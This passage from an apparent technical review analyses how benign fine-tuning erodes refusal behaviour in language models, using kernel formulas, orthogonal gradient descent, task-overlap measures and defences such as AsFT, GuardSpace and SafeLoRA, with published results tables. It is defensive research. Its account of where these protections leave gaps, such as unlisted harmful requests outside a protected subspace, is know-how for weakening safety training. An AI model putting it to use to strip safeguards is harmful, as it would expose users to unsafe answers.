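The residual measures how far the model's outputs on the new examples are from their targets. The inverse corrects for overlap between the new examples, so that two copies of an example don't count twice when $\lambda=0$. Multiplying by $K(x,B)$ then gives the change in the output at $x$. In the two-weight model from the introduction, $K(x,b)=1$, $K(b,b)=2$ and the residual is $-1$, so the output at $x$ changes by $-0.5$, as before.

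*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves this formula for a sequence of tasks, each starting from the weights that the previous one left. Like most work of this kind, the theorem assumes squared error. With the log loss that language models use, the coefficients $a$ have no closed form, but in the lazy regime the change at $x$ is still $K(x,B)\,a$ for some $a$, because every gradient step moves the weights along the gradients of the new examples.

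### Comparing the change with the margin

Suppose a higher output is safer, and take one new example with $K(x,b)=0.3$, $K(b,b)=1$, $\lambda=0$ and a residual of $-2$. The output at $x$ changes by $0.3\times(-2)=-0.6$. Fine-tuning therefore breaks the constraint at $x$ if the margin there was 0.5, but not if it was 0.7. A residual of $+2$ would instead widen the margin by 0.6. A penalty of $\lambda=1$ would halve the change to $-0.3$, so the constraint would hold even with a margin of 0.5, but the model would then make only half the change needed to fit the new example.

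The calculation uses the model's outputs and gradients before fine-tuning. It does not require the weights at that point to have minimised any old loss, or $x$ to have been in a training set.

Log-odds are a convenient scale for refusals. A required refusal probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, and a model that refuses with probability 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, so its margin is 1.65. Probability is a worse scale because early damage barely changes it. If the log-odds fall by 1, the model loses more than half of its margin, but its refusal probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.97.

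As in a linear model, the length of the weight change also limits the damage on inputs that nobody has checked. Bennani and colleagues show that this length depends only on the new data:

$$\|\Delta\|^2=r^\top\big(K(B,B)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}K(B,B)\,\big(K(B,B)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}r.$$

If no input in the constraint has a gradient longer than $G$, the output at any of those inputs can change by at most $G\|\Delta\|$. In the example $\|\Delta\|=2$, so with $G=1$ a margin of 2 would be enough for every input in the constraint. The output at $x$ changed by only 0.6. The bound is larger because it also covers inputs whose gradients are parallel to that of $b$.

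The kernel may also help explain Bach and colleagues' finding that examples with large gradients weakened safety training most. The gradient of an example's loss has length $|r|\,\|\phi(b)\|$. For a given angle between the two gradients, one step changes the output at $x$ in proportion to this length.

### From one input to a total over old inputs

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, apply the formula to an old task's test set. They define forgetting as the sum of the squared output changes on that set. Their Lemma 1 writes it, in the lazy regime, as

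$$\|\Phi_S\,(w_T-w_S)\|^2,$$

where $\Phi_S$ contains the gradients of the old test inputs, $w_S$ are the weights after the old task $S$, and $w_T$ the weights after the latest task $T$. The definition compares two models' outputs and never mentions the old targets, so it too works without an old-task optimum.

Their Theorem 1 inserts the formula for the weight change and splits the result into factors. Any matrix of gradients can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the outputs' response to each direction, and $U$ spreads the response over the individual inputs. Forgetting is then

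$$\Big\|\sum_{k=S+1}^{T} U_S\,\Sigma_S\,O_k\,M_k\,\tilde y_k\Big\|^2.$$

| Factor | Meaning | With one old input $x$ and one new input $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\tilde y_k$ | residual on task $k$ when training on it begins | $r$ |
| $M_k=\Sigma_k(\Sigma_k^2+\lambda I)^{-1}U_k^\top$ | converts the residual into movement along the new task's directions | $\|\phi(b)\|/(\|\phi(b)\|^2+\lambda)$ |
| $O_k=V_S^\top V_k$ | overlap between old and new directions | cosine of the angle between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(b)$ |
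| $\Sigma_S$ | sensitivity of the old outputs | $\|\phi(x)\|$ |
| $U_S$ | assigns the change to individual old inputs | 1 |

The product of the last column is $K(x,b)\,r/(K(b,b)+\lambda)$, the formula for a single input. Because the sum over tasks is inside the norm, a later task can cancel the drift an earlier one caused. Doan and colleagues then bound the total using the principal angles between old and new gradients.

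The theorem stops fitting a safety constraint when it adds up the squared changes across inputs. $U_S$, $\Sigma_S$ and $V_S$ depend on the test set, so a different list of harmful requests would give different values. Like an average loss, the total can also hide a single failure. It is 0.36 if 100 old outputs each fall by 0.06, and also if one output falls by 0.6 and the other 99 stay the same. If each output has a margin of 0.5, only the fall of 0.6 breaks the constraint. A developer can avoid the problem by listing the signed change for each input and comparing it with that input's margin.

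### Orthogonal gradient descent and its memory

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2019, is designed to prevent changes in the output on old examples. After each task, it stores the output gradients $\phi(x)$ for some of that task's examples. During later training, it subtracts from every update the part that lies along the stored gradients. The weight change $\Delta$ is then perpendicular to each stored $\phi(x)$, so in the lazy regime $\phi(x)\cdot\Delta=0$ and the output on those examples stays the same.

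Bennani and colleagues prove that OGD leaves the output unchanged on every old training example whose gradient is in memory, however many tasks follow. They assume unlimited memory so that the result covers all old examples. A gradient has one entry per weight, so each gradient for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and the gradients for 1,000 harmful prompts would take up 14 terabytes. They used small networks in some of their experiments because of this memory requirement.

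Storing more gradients would not solve the problem for a constraint on inputs that nobody can list. If OGD stores $M$ linearly independent gradients, a model with $d$ weights can learn in only $d-M$ independent directions. If the gradients of harmful requests span the whole space, as the inputs did in the regression example, storing enough of them to protect every request prevents any update. With LoRA, each gradient takes much less storage because only the added matrices train, but the model starts with correspondingly fewer directions in which to learn.

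Storing only some of the safety gradients can increase the damage elsewhere. Suppose a model with two weights has the gradient $(1,0)$ on the new example and the gradients $(0.3,0.95)$ and $(0.3,-0.95)$ on two harmful requests. With a residual of $-2$, ordinary training changes the weights by $(-2,0)$ and lowers both safety outputs by 0.6. If OGD stores only the gradient $(0.3,0.95)$, the weights change by about $(-2,0.63)$. The output on the stored request stays the same, but the output on the other request falls by 1.2. If OGD stores both gradients, no direction is left for the update, so the model can't learn the new example. If both requests had margins of 0.7, ordinary training would have satisfied the constraint.

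OGD is too strict here because it forbids any change, including a rise in the margin. An earlier method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), corrects an update only if it would raise the loss on stored examples. Doan and colleagues point out that with squared error, the loss gradient is the residual times $\phi(x)$, so an old example that the model fits perfectly has a loss gradient of zero and gets no protection. For a constraint, one could store the gradient of the margin instead and allow each margin to shrink as long as it stays above zero. That would permit the ordinary update in the example, but it would still protect only the listed requests.

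If the gradients of old inputs lie close to a few shared directions, storing those directions protects many inputs at once, including ones that nobody listed. PCA-OGD, Doan and colleagues' variant of OGD, stores the directions along which the old gradients vary most. On rotated images of handwritten digits, 200 directions captured about 91% of the variation, and PCA-OGD lost 11.7 percentage points of accuracy to forgetting, compared with 16.5 for OGD and 29.6 for plain training. But the 91% is an average, so the gradient of a rare kind of harmful request could lie almost entirely in the part that the method discards.

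Bennani and colleagues also tested whether the stored gradients stay valid. They compared OGD with OGD+, a version that recomputes the old gradients after each task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points.

| Images | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
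| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

On the digits, recomputing helped a lot, which suggests that the gradients had changed and OGD was protecting outdated directions. On the objects and birds it made no difference, and Bennani and colleagues conclude that the gradients there were nearly constant. Both versions still forgot 13 to 22 points on these images. If the gradients were nearly constant, the most likely cause of the forgetting is OGD's limited memory, since the theorem doesn't cover old inputs whose gradients OGD didn't store.

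### Whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic test on language models, in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, on 14 text-classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, five times each. They also solved each task using only the kernel computed before fine-tuning. The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score on 12 of the tasks, and on 8 of these, fine-tuning was lazy by their criteria.

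| Task, 64 examples per label | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Question types (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The criteria were generous. A run counted as lazy if the linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel's entries differed by less than 200% on average, so a typical entry could nearly triple. That may be enough to explain why fine-tuning works, but a margin of 0.5 requires much more precision.

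Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning becomes lazy as the network gets wider if the original model already nearly solves the task when given a suitable prompt. The failures are consistent with this result. For TREC, the prompt was just a colon, which gave little information about the task. Benign instruction data in a chat model's usual format may well satisfy the condition. But laziness only makes the formula accurate, and the change it predicts can still break the constraint.

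The right kernel also depends on the optimiser. Developers often train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to recent gradients. Early in training, its steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradient's entries, and Malladi and colleagues show that the right kernel is then $\phi(x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\phi(x'))$. Using the ordinary kernel could give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the change at $x$. On AG News the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam wasn't lazy, probably because the best results came from a larger learning rate.

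In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured the error of the linear approximation directly, using RoBERTa-base with LoRA. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version was 0.21 on a grammar task and 0.54 on film reviews. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting weights reduced these to 0.14 and 0.43 and hardly affected accuracy. On film reviews, however, a very weak penalty slightly increased the divergence. For comparison, a fall in refusal probability from 0.99 to 0.90 has a divergence of 0.07. Although the tasks are different, errors of this size could easily hide a broken constraint. The theoretical limit on the gap between the two models offers little help, because it keeps growing with training time even when the penalty is strong.

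Evidence from larger models is more favourable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a language model changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction. A change in size alone would not affect the predicted change at convergence with $\lambda=0$, because a constant multiplying the whole kernel cancels between $K(x,B)$ and the inverse of $K(B,B)$. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and found a mean weight drift below 0.011 in every group of parameters. They cite this small drift to justify using the gradients at the starting weights throughout, but they treat the kernel as a guide to designing a training method rather than an exact description of training.

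Even if the kernel keeps nearly the same direction, the error in the predicted change at one input can be large. Suppose two kernels for the pair $x$ and $b$ both have $K(x,x)=K(b,b)=1$, but $K(x,b)$ is 0.3 in the first and 0.53 in the second. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. With a residual of $-2$, the predicted change at $x$ is $-0.6$ under the first kernel and $-1.06$ under the second, so if the margin is 0.8, the constraint is predicted to hold under the first and fail under the second.

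### When the kernel changes

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks with different values of a parameter $\gamma_0$, which makes training lazy near 0 and gives full feature learning at 1. As $\gamma_0$ increased, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply, along with the change in the network's internal features. The formula is therefore least reliable where forgetting is worst. On a sequence of object-recognition tasks, average accuracy was highest at about $\gamma_0=0.1$, where the network still learned new tasks well but hadn't started to forget much.

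Graldi and colleagues tested no language models, but two of their other results bear on chat models. When tasks were more similar, the threshold moved to a higher $\gamma_0$. And when the first task was varied enough, with 40 classes of images instead of 2, the features hardly changed on later tasks, even at high $\gamma_0$. They compare this to pretraining, and a language model's very extensive pretraining is a reason to expect fairly lazy fine-tuning. But they also found that longer training and larger learning rates change the kernel more, so Cao and colleagues' 200-step runs are probably closer to lazy than Alssum and colleagues' runs, whose settings imply roughly 3,000 steps.

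Part of the formula survives without laziness. If the steps are very small, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=\sum_{b\in B}K_t(x,b)\,\big(y_b-f_t(b)\big),$$

where $K_t$ is the kernel at time $t$. Graldi and colleagues use this equation for any degree of feature learning. Adding up the rate over the whole run gives the exact change, but doing so requires the kernel at every moment of training. By then the fine-tuned model exists, and running it on $x$ is simpler.

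Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, look for an assumption between a constant kernel and none. For a single step on an example $b$, they write the change in the log-probabilities at $x$ as

$$-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x)\,K(x,b)\,\mathcal{G}(b),$$

plus an error of order $\eta^2$. $\mathcal{G}(b)$ is the model's predicted probabilities on $b$ minus the wanted ones, $K$ is now a matrix with an entry for every pair of possible tokens, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. To draw conclusions about many steps, they assume only that the relative influence of $b$ on different inputs stays fairly stable.

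In a small network for handwritten digits, the kernel's size kept changing for hundreds of passes over the data, but the ranking of which digits most affected each other was mostly stable. For language models, the full kernel took too much computation, so researchers tracked a lower bound on its size and the average direction of the changes. Both were fairly steady. A developer could use a stable ranking to choose which harmful requests to test first after fine-tuning, but would need the kernel's actual size to show that a change is smaller than the margin.

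Their method can track the log-probability of any particular reply, whereas a safety constraint concerns the total probability of all unacceptable replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the same decomposition to refusals and simplifies it by considering only the first token of the reply. This shortcut is reasonable when refusals open with stock phrases, but it misses a model that apologizes and then answers anyway.

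One could test the formula directly for safety by using the kernel before benign fine-tuning to predict how the log-odds will change on each of a set of harmful requests, then comparing the predictions with the measured changes. Malladi and colleagues, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, and Kowsher and Chen tested ordinary tasks, where an error on a few inputs matters much less.

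## Task overlap and the angle between subspaces

To use the kernel formula, a developer needs the gradient of each harmful request, including requests nobody has written down. A single number measuring how much the new data overlap with the safety data would be easier to obtain, and several researchers have used such numbers to explain or predict forgetting. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they use "overlap" to mean different things.

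### Four meanings of overlap

| Objects compared | Typical measure | Role of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or output gradients of two tasks | principal angles between the subspaces they span | none |
| Target functions of two tasks | similarity of the two rules that turn inputs into outputs | everything |
| A model's internal representations of two datasets | cosine similarity of hidden activations | only through the text of the answers |
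| Weight updates from two training runs | angles between the main directions of movement | they shape both updates |

These measures can disagree. In the two-weight model, training on task B lowers the old output if B's target is 0 and raises it if the target is 2. The angle between the inputs is the same in both cases, and the two weight updates lie on the same line, so a measure that compares subspaces gives the same result for the harmful update and the harmless one.

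The similarity between two inputs' internal representations is related to the kernel. If a network's last layer multiplies the hidden activations $h(x)$ by a weight vector $v$, the gradient of the output with respect to $v$ is $h(x)$, so the last layer's contribution to the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs' final activations. Other layers also contribute, and LoRA usually leaves the last layer frozen, so this similarity is only a proxy for the kernel in most fine-tuning runs.

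### Whether aligned tasks forget more

From their exact expression for forgetting in the lazy regime, Doan and colleagues derive a bound in terms of angles. For one later task it is

$$\text{forgetting} \;\le\; \sigma_1^2\,\cos^2\theta_1\,\|M\tilde y\|^2.$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the smallest principal angle between the old and new gradients, $\sigma_1$ is the largest change in the old outputs that a weight change of length 1 can cause, and $M\tilde y$ is the new task's residual converted into a weight change. Since the cosine grows as the tasks align, the paper concludes that aligned tasks cause more forgetting.

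For several later tasks, the paper's Corollary 1 adds one such term per task, but the sum should be multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose two later tasks each have one example, with a gradient of length 1 at 60 degrees to an old gradient of length 1, and each starts with a residual of $-1$. With a negligible penalty, each task lowers the old output by 0.5. The output falls by 1 in total, so the forgetting, which is the square of that fall, is also 1, but the corollary's sum is only $0.25+0.25$. The missing factor doesn't affect the comparison of angles.

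In Evron and colleagues' 2022 two-task formula, by contrast, forgetting is greatest when the tasks are 45 degrees apart, and nearly aligned tasks cause almost none. Both theories describe models that are linear in their weights, and the residual explains why they disagree.

For one old and one new example whose gradients have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, and with no penalty, the expression of Doan and colleagues gives a forgetting of $\cos^2\theta\,r^2$, where $r$ is the residual on the new example. Under joint realisability, this residual is the inner product of the new input with the remaining error $e=w^*-w_1$. Since $e$ is perpendicular to the old input, the residual is at most $\sin\theta\,\|e\|$. The forgetting is therefore at most $\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta\,\|e\|^2$, which is the formula of Evron and colleagues.

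| Angle | Forgetting if the residual is always 1 | Largest squared residual if $\lVert e\rVert=1$ | Forgetting in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Greater alignment between tasks therefore leads to more forgetting only when the residuals are equal. Doan and colleagues point out that a zero residual means no forgetting, so the two theorems are compatible. The conflict comes from the summary "more alignment, more forgetting", which omits the residual.

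The residual can be large even when the tasks are jointly realisable. Two inputs one degree apart can have any pair of targets, and a residual of 1 puts the shared solution about 57 units away. Evron and colleagues exclude this by requiring $\|w^*\|\le1$, which in effect assumes that nearly identical inputs need nearly identical outputs. That is reasonable for their motivating example, a pedestrian detector trained in one country after another, but much less so for safety, where a harmful request and a harmless one may differ by a few words and need opposite responses.

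### Similar target functions

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied the similarity of target functions. Each task has a fixed "teacher" network that generates its targets, and a "student" network learns from one teacher and then the other. Both tasks draw random inputs from the same distribution, so the input subspaces coincide and only the functions differ. In the main analysis, each teacher has one hidden neuron, the student has two, and the similarity $V$ is the cosine between the teachers' input weights. They derived equations for the student's error that are exact for infinitely long inputs and closely matched simulations with inputs of 10,000 numbers.

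Forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity. With identical teachers, the error on the first task rose quickly after the switch, because the student starts the second task with new output weights, but then settled at a low level. With perpendicular teachers, the error also stayed fairly low. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can devote one hidden neuron to each perpendicular teacher, and that partly similar teachers are harder to separate.

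They also contrast their networks, whose features change during training, with the lazy networks of Doan and colleagues. This contrast can't fully explain the different results, since the linear model of Evron and colleagues has fixed features and shows the same intermediate peak. The two peaks also don't confirm each other, because one concerns the angle between different inputs and the other concerns two functions of the same inputs.

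In wider networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of two tasks' features separately from the similarity of their readouts, the output weights that combine the features. Sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into small and large can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features but can use the same readout. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when feature similarity and readout similarity were about equal.

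Peak forgetting was lowest when the tasks had perpendicular features and identical readouts, but after long training, forgetting was lowest when the tasks were identical. A ranking of datasets by danger could therefore change with the length of the fine-tuning run.

The analogy to a chat model is weak because the student keeps separate output weights for each task, while a chat model answers harmful and harmless requests through the same output layer. Also, $V$ compares two functions on the same inputs, but a customer's benign dataset doesn't specify any reply to a harmful request, so $V$ is undefined for safety training and that dataset.

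### Where benign fine-tuning falls

A small linear example shows how benign data could interfere with refusals. Each request has two features, one that marks an instruction and one that marks harmful content. A harmless request is $(1,0)$ and a harmful one is $(1,1)$, so they are 45 degrees apart. The model's output is the log-odds of refusal. With weights $(-3,\,7.6)$, it refuses the harmless request with probability 0.05 and the harmful one with probability 0.99.

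Suppose fine-tuning on the harmless request lowers its log-odds from $-3$ to $-5$. The weights become $(-5,\,7.6)$, and the log-odds on the harmful request fall from 4.6 to 2.6. The model now refuses the harmful request with probability 0.93, below the required 0.95. The weights $(-5,\,9.6)$ would have fitted the new data and kept the log-odds on the harmful request at 4.6, so the two demands were compatible. This is the intermediate case of Evron and colleagues, in which the inputs partly overlap and the demands don't conflict. If the log-odds on the harmless request had already been $-5$, the residual would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

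Chat models already comply with most harmless instructions, so the residual that directly concerns refusal is probably small. But a customer's data also differ from the model's outputs in length, tone and format, and those residuals change the weights too. Their effect on refusals depends on which directions they share with harmful requests, which can only be determined by measuring real models.

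### Choosing safety data by similarity

In the most direct experiment on language models, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, 2025) varied the safety data and kept the later data fixed. They trained Llama-2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safe replies to harmful prompts. For each later dataset, they compared safety subsets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples, chosen either at random or for high or low similarity to that dataset, as measured by a model's final hidden activations. They then fine-tuned the models on the later dataset and counted the answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe.

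| Model and safety subset | Later data | High similarity | Random | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, 5,000 | chat summaries (SAMSum) | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, 1,000 | chat summaries | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca plus some safety examples | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 100 harmful question-answer pairs | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
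| 13B, 5,000 | chat summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Hsiung and colleagues report that low similarity reduces unsafe answers by up to 10.33 percentage points. That gap occurs twice in the table, for the 7B model with safety examples added to Alpaca and for the 13B model on chat summaries. For the 7B model on purely benign data, the gap is between 3.0 and 7.3 points. Almost all the reported rates are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test prompts, so a gap of 3 points is about nine answers. Two rows don't follow the pattern. The low-similarity subset did worst on the harmful pairs, and the random subset did worst with 1,000 examples and Alpaca.

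Some of the 13B gap probably existed before fine-tuning, when the 13B models with 5,000 low-similarity examples averaged 10.3% unsafe answers and those with high-similarity examples averaged 16.7%.

The amount of safety data also mattered. After training on the full set of about 7,700 safe replies, the undefended 7B model gave 32.3% unsafe answers after Alpaca and 29.7% after the chat summaries, both lower than with any subset. The full set includes the high-similarity examples, so a developer gains nothing by removing them. The effect of similarity is in the direction Doan and colleagues would predict for equal residuals. But three levels of similarity are too few to reveal an intermediate peak, and the study doesn't measure residuals.

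### Directions in the weights

Several proposed defences assume that safety training changes the weights along a few directions, which later training could avoid. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the aligned and base models and found the directions in which it was largest. They repeated this with base models they had trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful answers, and kept only part of each weight update.

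Harmfulness and mathematical ability changed together when these directions were kept or removed. If the directions were specific to safety, only harmfulness would have changed. The results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B after training on the mixture are typical. A judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
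| Half of all directions, chosen at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Half of all directions, the strongest from alignment | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

The alignment directions made the update more effective for both purposes, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they are directions of general learning.

They also compared whole updates, using the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the updates' main directions. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If there were a safety subspace, harmful fine-tuning should overlap strongly with alignment, since the two have opposite effects on the same behaviour. In the models trained only on safe answers, the strongest overlap was between the useful update and the safety update.

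This is good evidence against the existence of a set of large weight directions used only for safety, but weaker evidence about what fine-tuning will do. The useful and harmful updates start from the same model and both train it to answer questions, which could give them common directions regardless of content. The measure also ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse count as overlapping completely.

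Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations, where harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with mathematics problems than with other harmful prompts. Cao and colleagues found that a linear probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Both findings can hold because two groups of points can span the same subspace and still lie on opposite sides of a plane.

*AsFT* (AAAI 2026) defends the idea of a special direction. It defines the alignment direction as the aligned weights minus the base weights, and penalizes the part of the fine-tuning update perpendicular to that direction. It does this because models tolerated much larger changes along the alignment direction than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning before their safety failed. The changes were about 13 times as large for Llama-2, 44 times for Qwen-2 and 67 times for Gemma-2.

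The penalty works well when the customer's data contain harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, it reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% after training on news topics and from 56.0% to 14.4% after mathematics, with no loss of accuracy on either task. With purely benign news data, the rate was already low, and the penalty reduced it from 2.4% to 1.6%.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from the alignment direction. That direction had an average cosine of 0.0006 with harmful updates and 0.008 with random directions. In both cases, more than 99.99% of the squared length is perpendicular to the alignment direction. If the penalty applies to everything outside that single direction, it is nearly the same as a penalty on the length of the whole update. In the experiments, penalizing movement along the alignment direction didn't help, but there was almost no movement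 in that direction to penalize. The baselines don't include a plain penalty on the length of the update, which would have been a more useful comparison.

### A guardrail built from prompts

Another way to define a safety subspace uses the activations that harmful prompts produce. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, call their method GuardSpace. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the vectors that enter each layer as the columns of a matrix $X$. They then construct a projector $P$ onto the null space, which contains the directions perpendicular to all those vectors, so $PX=0$. If fine-tuning can change a layer's weights $W$ only by some $\Delta P$, then

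$$(W+\Delta P)\,X = WX.$$

The layer's outputs on these prompts stay the same however large $\Delta$ becomes. If every trained layer has this property, each layer in the network receives the same inputs as before. The guarantee is exact and doesn't need the lazy regime, unlike the one for orthogonal gradient descent. Because the projector stays fixed, training also can't drift into sensitive directions for these prompts, a problem in curvature theories. But the vectors come from the prompts alone, so the exact guarantee extends only to the first token of the reply. Later tokens produce new activations that $X$ may not contain.

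After fine-tuning on mathematics with 10% harmful data, Llama-2-7B-Chat with GuardSpace gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of malicious prompts that the method hadn't used. The rate was 56.0% with ordinary LoRA, 14.4% with AsFT and 4.4% before any fine-tuning. GuardSpace also starts the trainable matrices from parts of the weights that matter little on harmful prompts, but most of the reduction came from the projector, since the rate without it was 52.0%. With purely benign mathematics data, the rates were much closer together, at 8.8% for LoRA, 2.8% for GuardSpace and 2.4% for AsFT.

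The negative results of Ponkshe and colleagues don't rule this method out. The researchers took their subspaces from differences between weights, and a direction that alignment hardly changed can still affect the answer to a harmful prompt. GuardSpace only needs enough directions that the listed prompts don't use, even if no direction serves safety alone. The fine-tuned models' good mathematics scores suggest that enough remained.

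### Opposite advice about the same movement

AsFT treats movement away from its safety direction as dangerous, while null-space methods consider movement away from their safety subspace harmless, and both can be right about different inputs. Suppose safety training moved a two-weight model from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and the model's output on every harmful request must be at least 0.4. The developer has listed only one harmful request, $(1,0)$, so the alignment direction is the same as the protected input direction.

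A null-space method lets fine-tuning change $w_2$ freely, because $w_2$ has no effect on the listed request. If fine-tuning lowers $w_2$ by 0.7, the output on the listed request stays at 1, but the output on an unlisted harmful request $(1,1)$ falls from 1 to 0.3 and breaks the constraint. AsFT would have helped here, because it penalises changes to $w_2$. But AsFT leaves $w_1$ free to move in either direction, and lowering it by 1 restores the untrained model. In a real network, too, moving backwards along the whole alignment direction leads exactly to the base model, which refuses almost nothing, so the alignment direction can be safe only for a limited distance.

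### Preserved geometry and preserved safety

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined whether a model that keeps its original geometry also stays safe. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 stored prompts, most of them harmful. Supervised replay trained the model on written refusals and answers to these prompts, while distillation trained it to match its original outputs on them. The researchers also tracked the refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

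| Model and training | Cosine with original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered | Difficult harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
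| Llama, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning and supervised replay rotated Mistral's refusal direction by almost the same amount, but the model answered 70% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 1% after replay. Distillation preserved the direction best, but it also preserved the original model's faults. A safety constraint doesn't require preserving unacceptable behaviour, so similarity to the original model is the wrong target for Mistral. It is a better target for Llama, except that the original Llama model refused so many harmless requests.

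The order of the tasks mattered too. Training on science questions raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests by 4.6 points when it came first, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points in the two sequences where it came last. A fixed overlap between the safety data and the science questions alone can't explain this difference. Earlier tasks may have used up much of the margin without changing many answers, or altered the residual or the features that the science questions acted on.

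Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied SafeLoRA, an earlier defence that projects some weight updates onto a subspace derived from alignment. At one shared setting, it reduced Llama's compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised its refusal of difficult harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%, still below the original model's 72.4%. On Mistral, compliance rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. When they projected every update in one Mistral sequence, compliance fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's rate. They didn't measure how well the projected models still performed the new tasks, so the projection may have undone much of the fine-tuning.

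### Whether unlisted requests share a subspace

Null-space methods assume that a sample of harmful prompts reveals the directions involved in all harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues aim to limit the change in the model's response to every harmful prompt, but they enforce this limit on a sample. They expect the protection to generalise if the sample covers enough kinds of malicious request. Their best evidence comes from varying the sample size. With 120 prompts, the fine-tuned model gave 24.8% unsafe answers. The rate was 4.4% with 220 prompts and stayed between 3.6% and 5.2% as the sample grew to 520. Samples from three different prompt collections gave similar results. Ordinary harmful requests therefore seem to share most of their directions.

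A constraint can fail even when the protected subspace contains nearly all of a request's gradient. Suppose the gradient of an unlisted request has length 1, and 95% of its squared length lies in the protected subspace. The part outside has length $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$. In the lazy regime, an update of length 10 that avoids the protected subspace can then lower that request's refusal log-odds by 2.2, which exceeds the margin of 1.65 in the earlier log-odds example.

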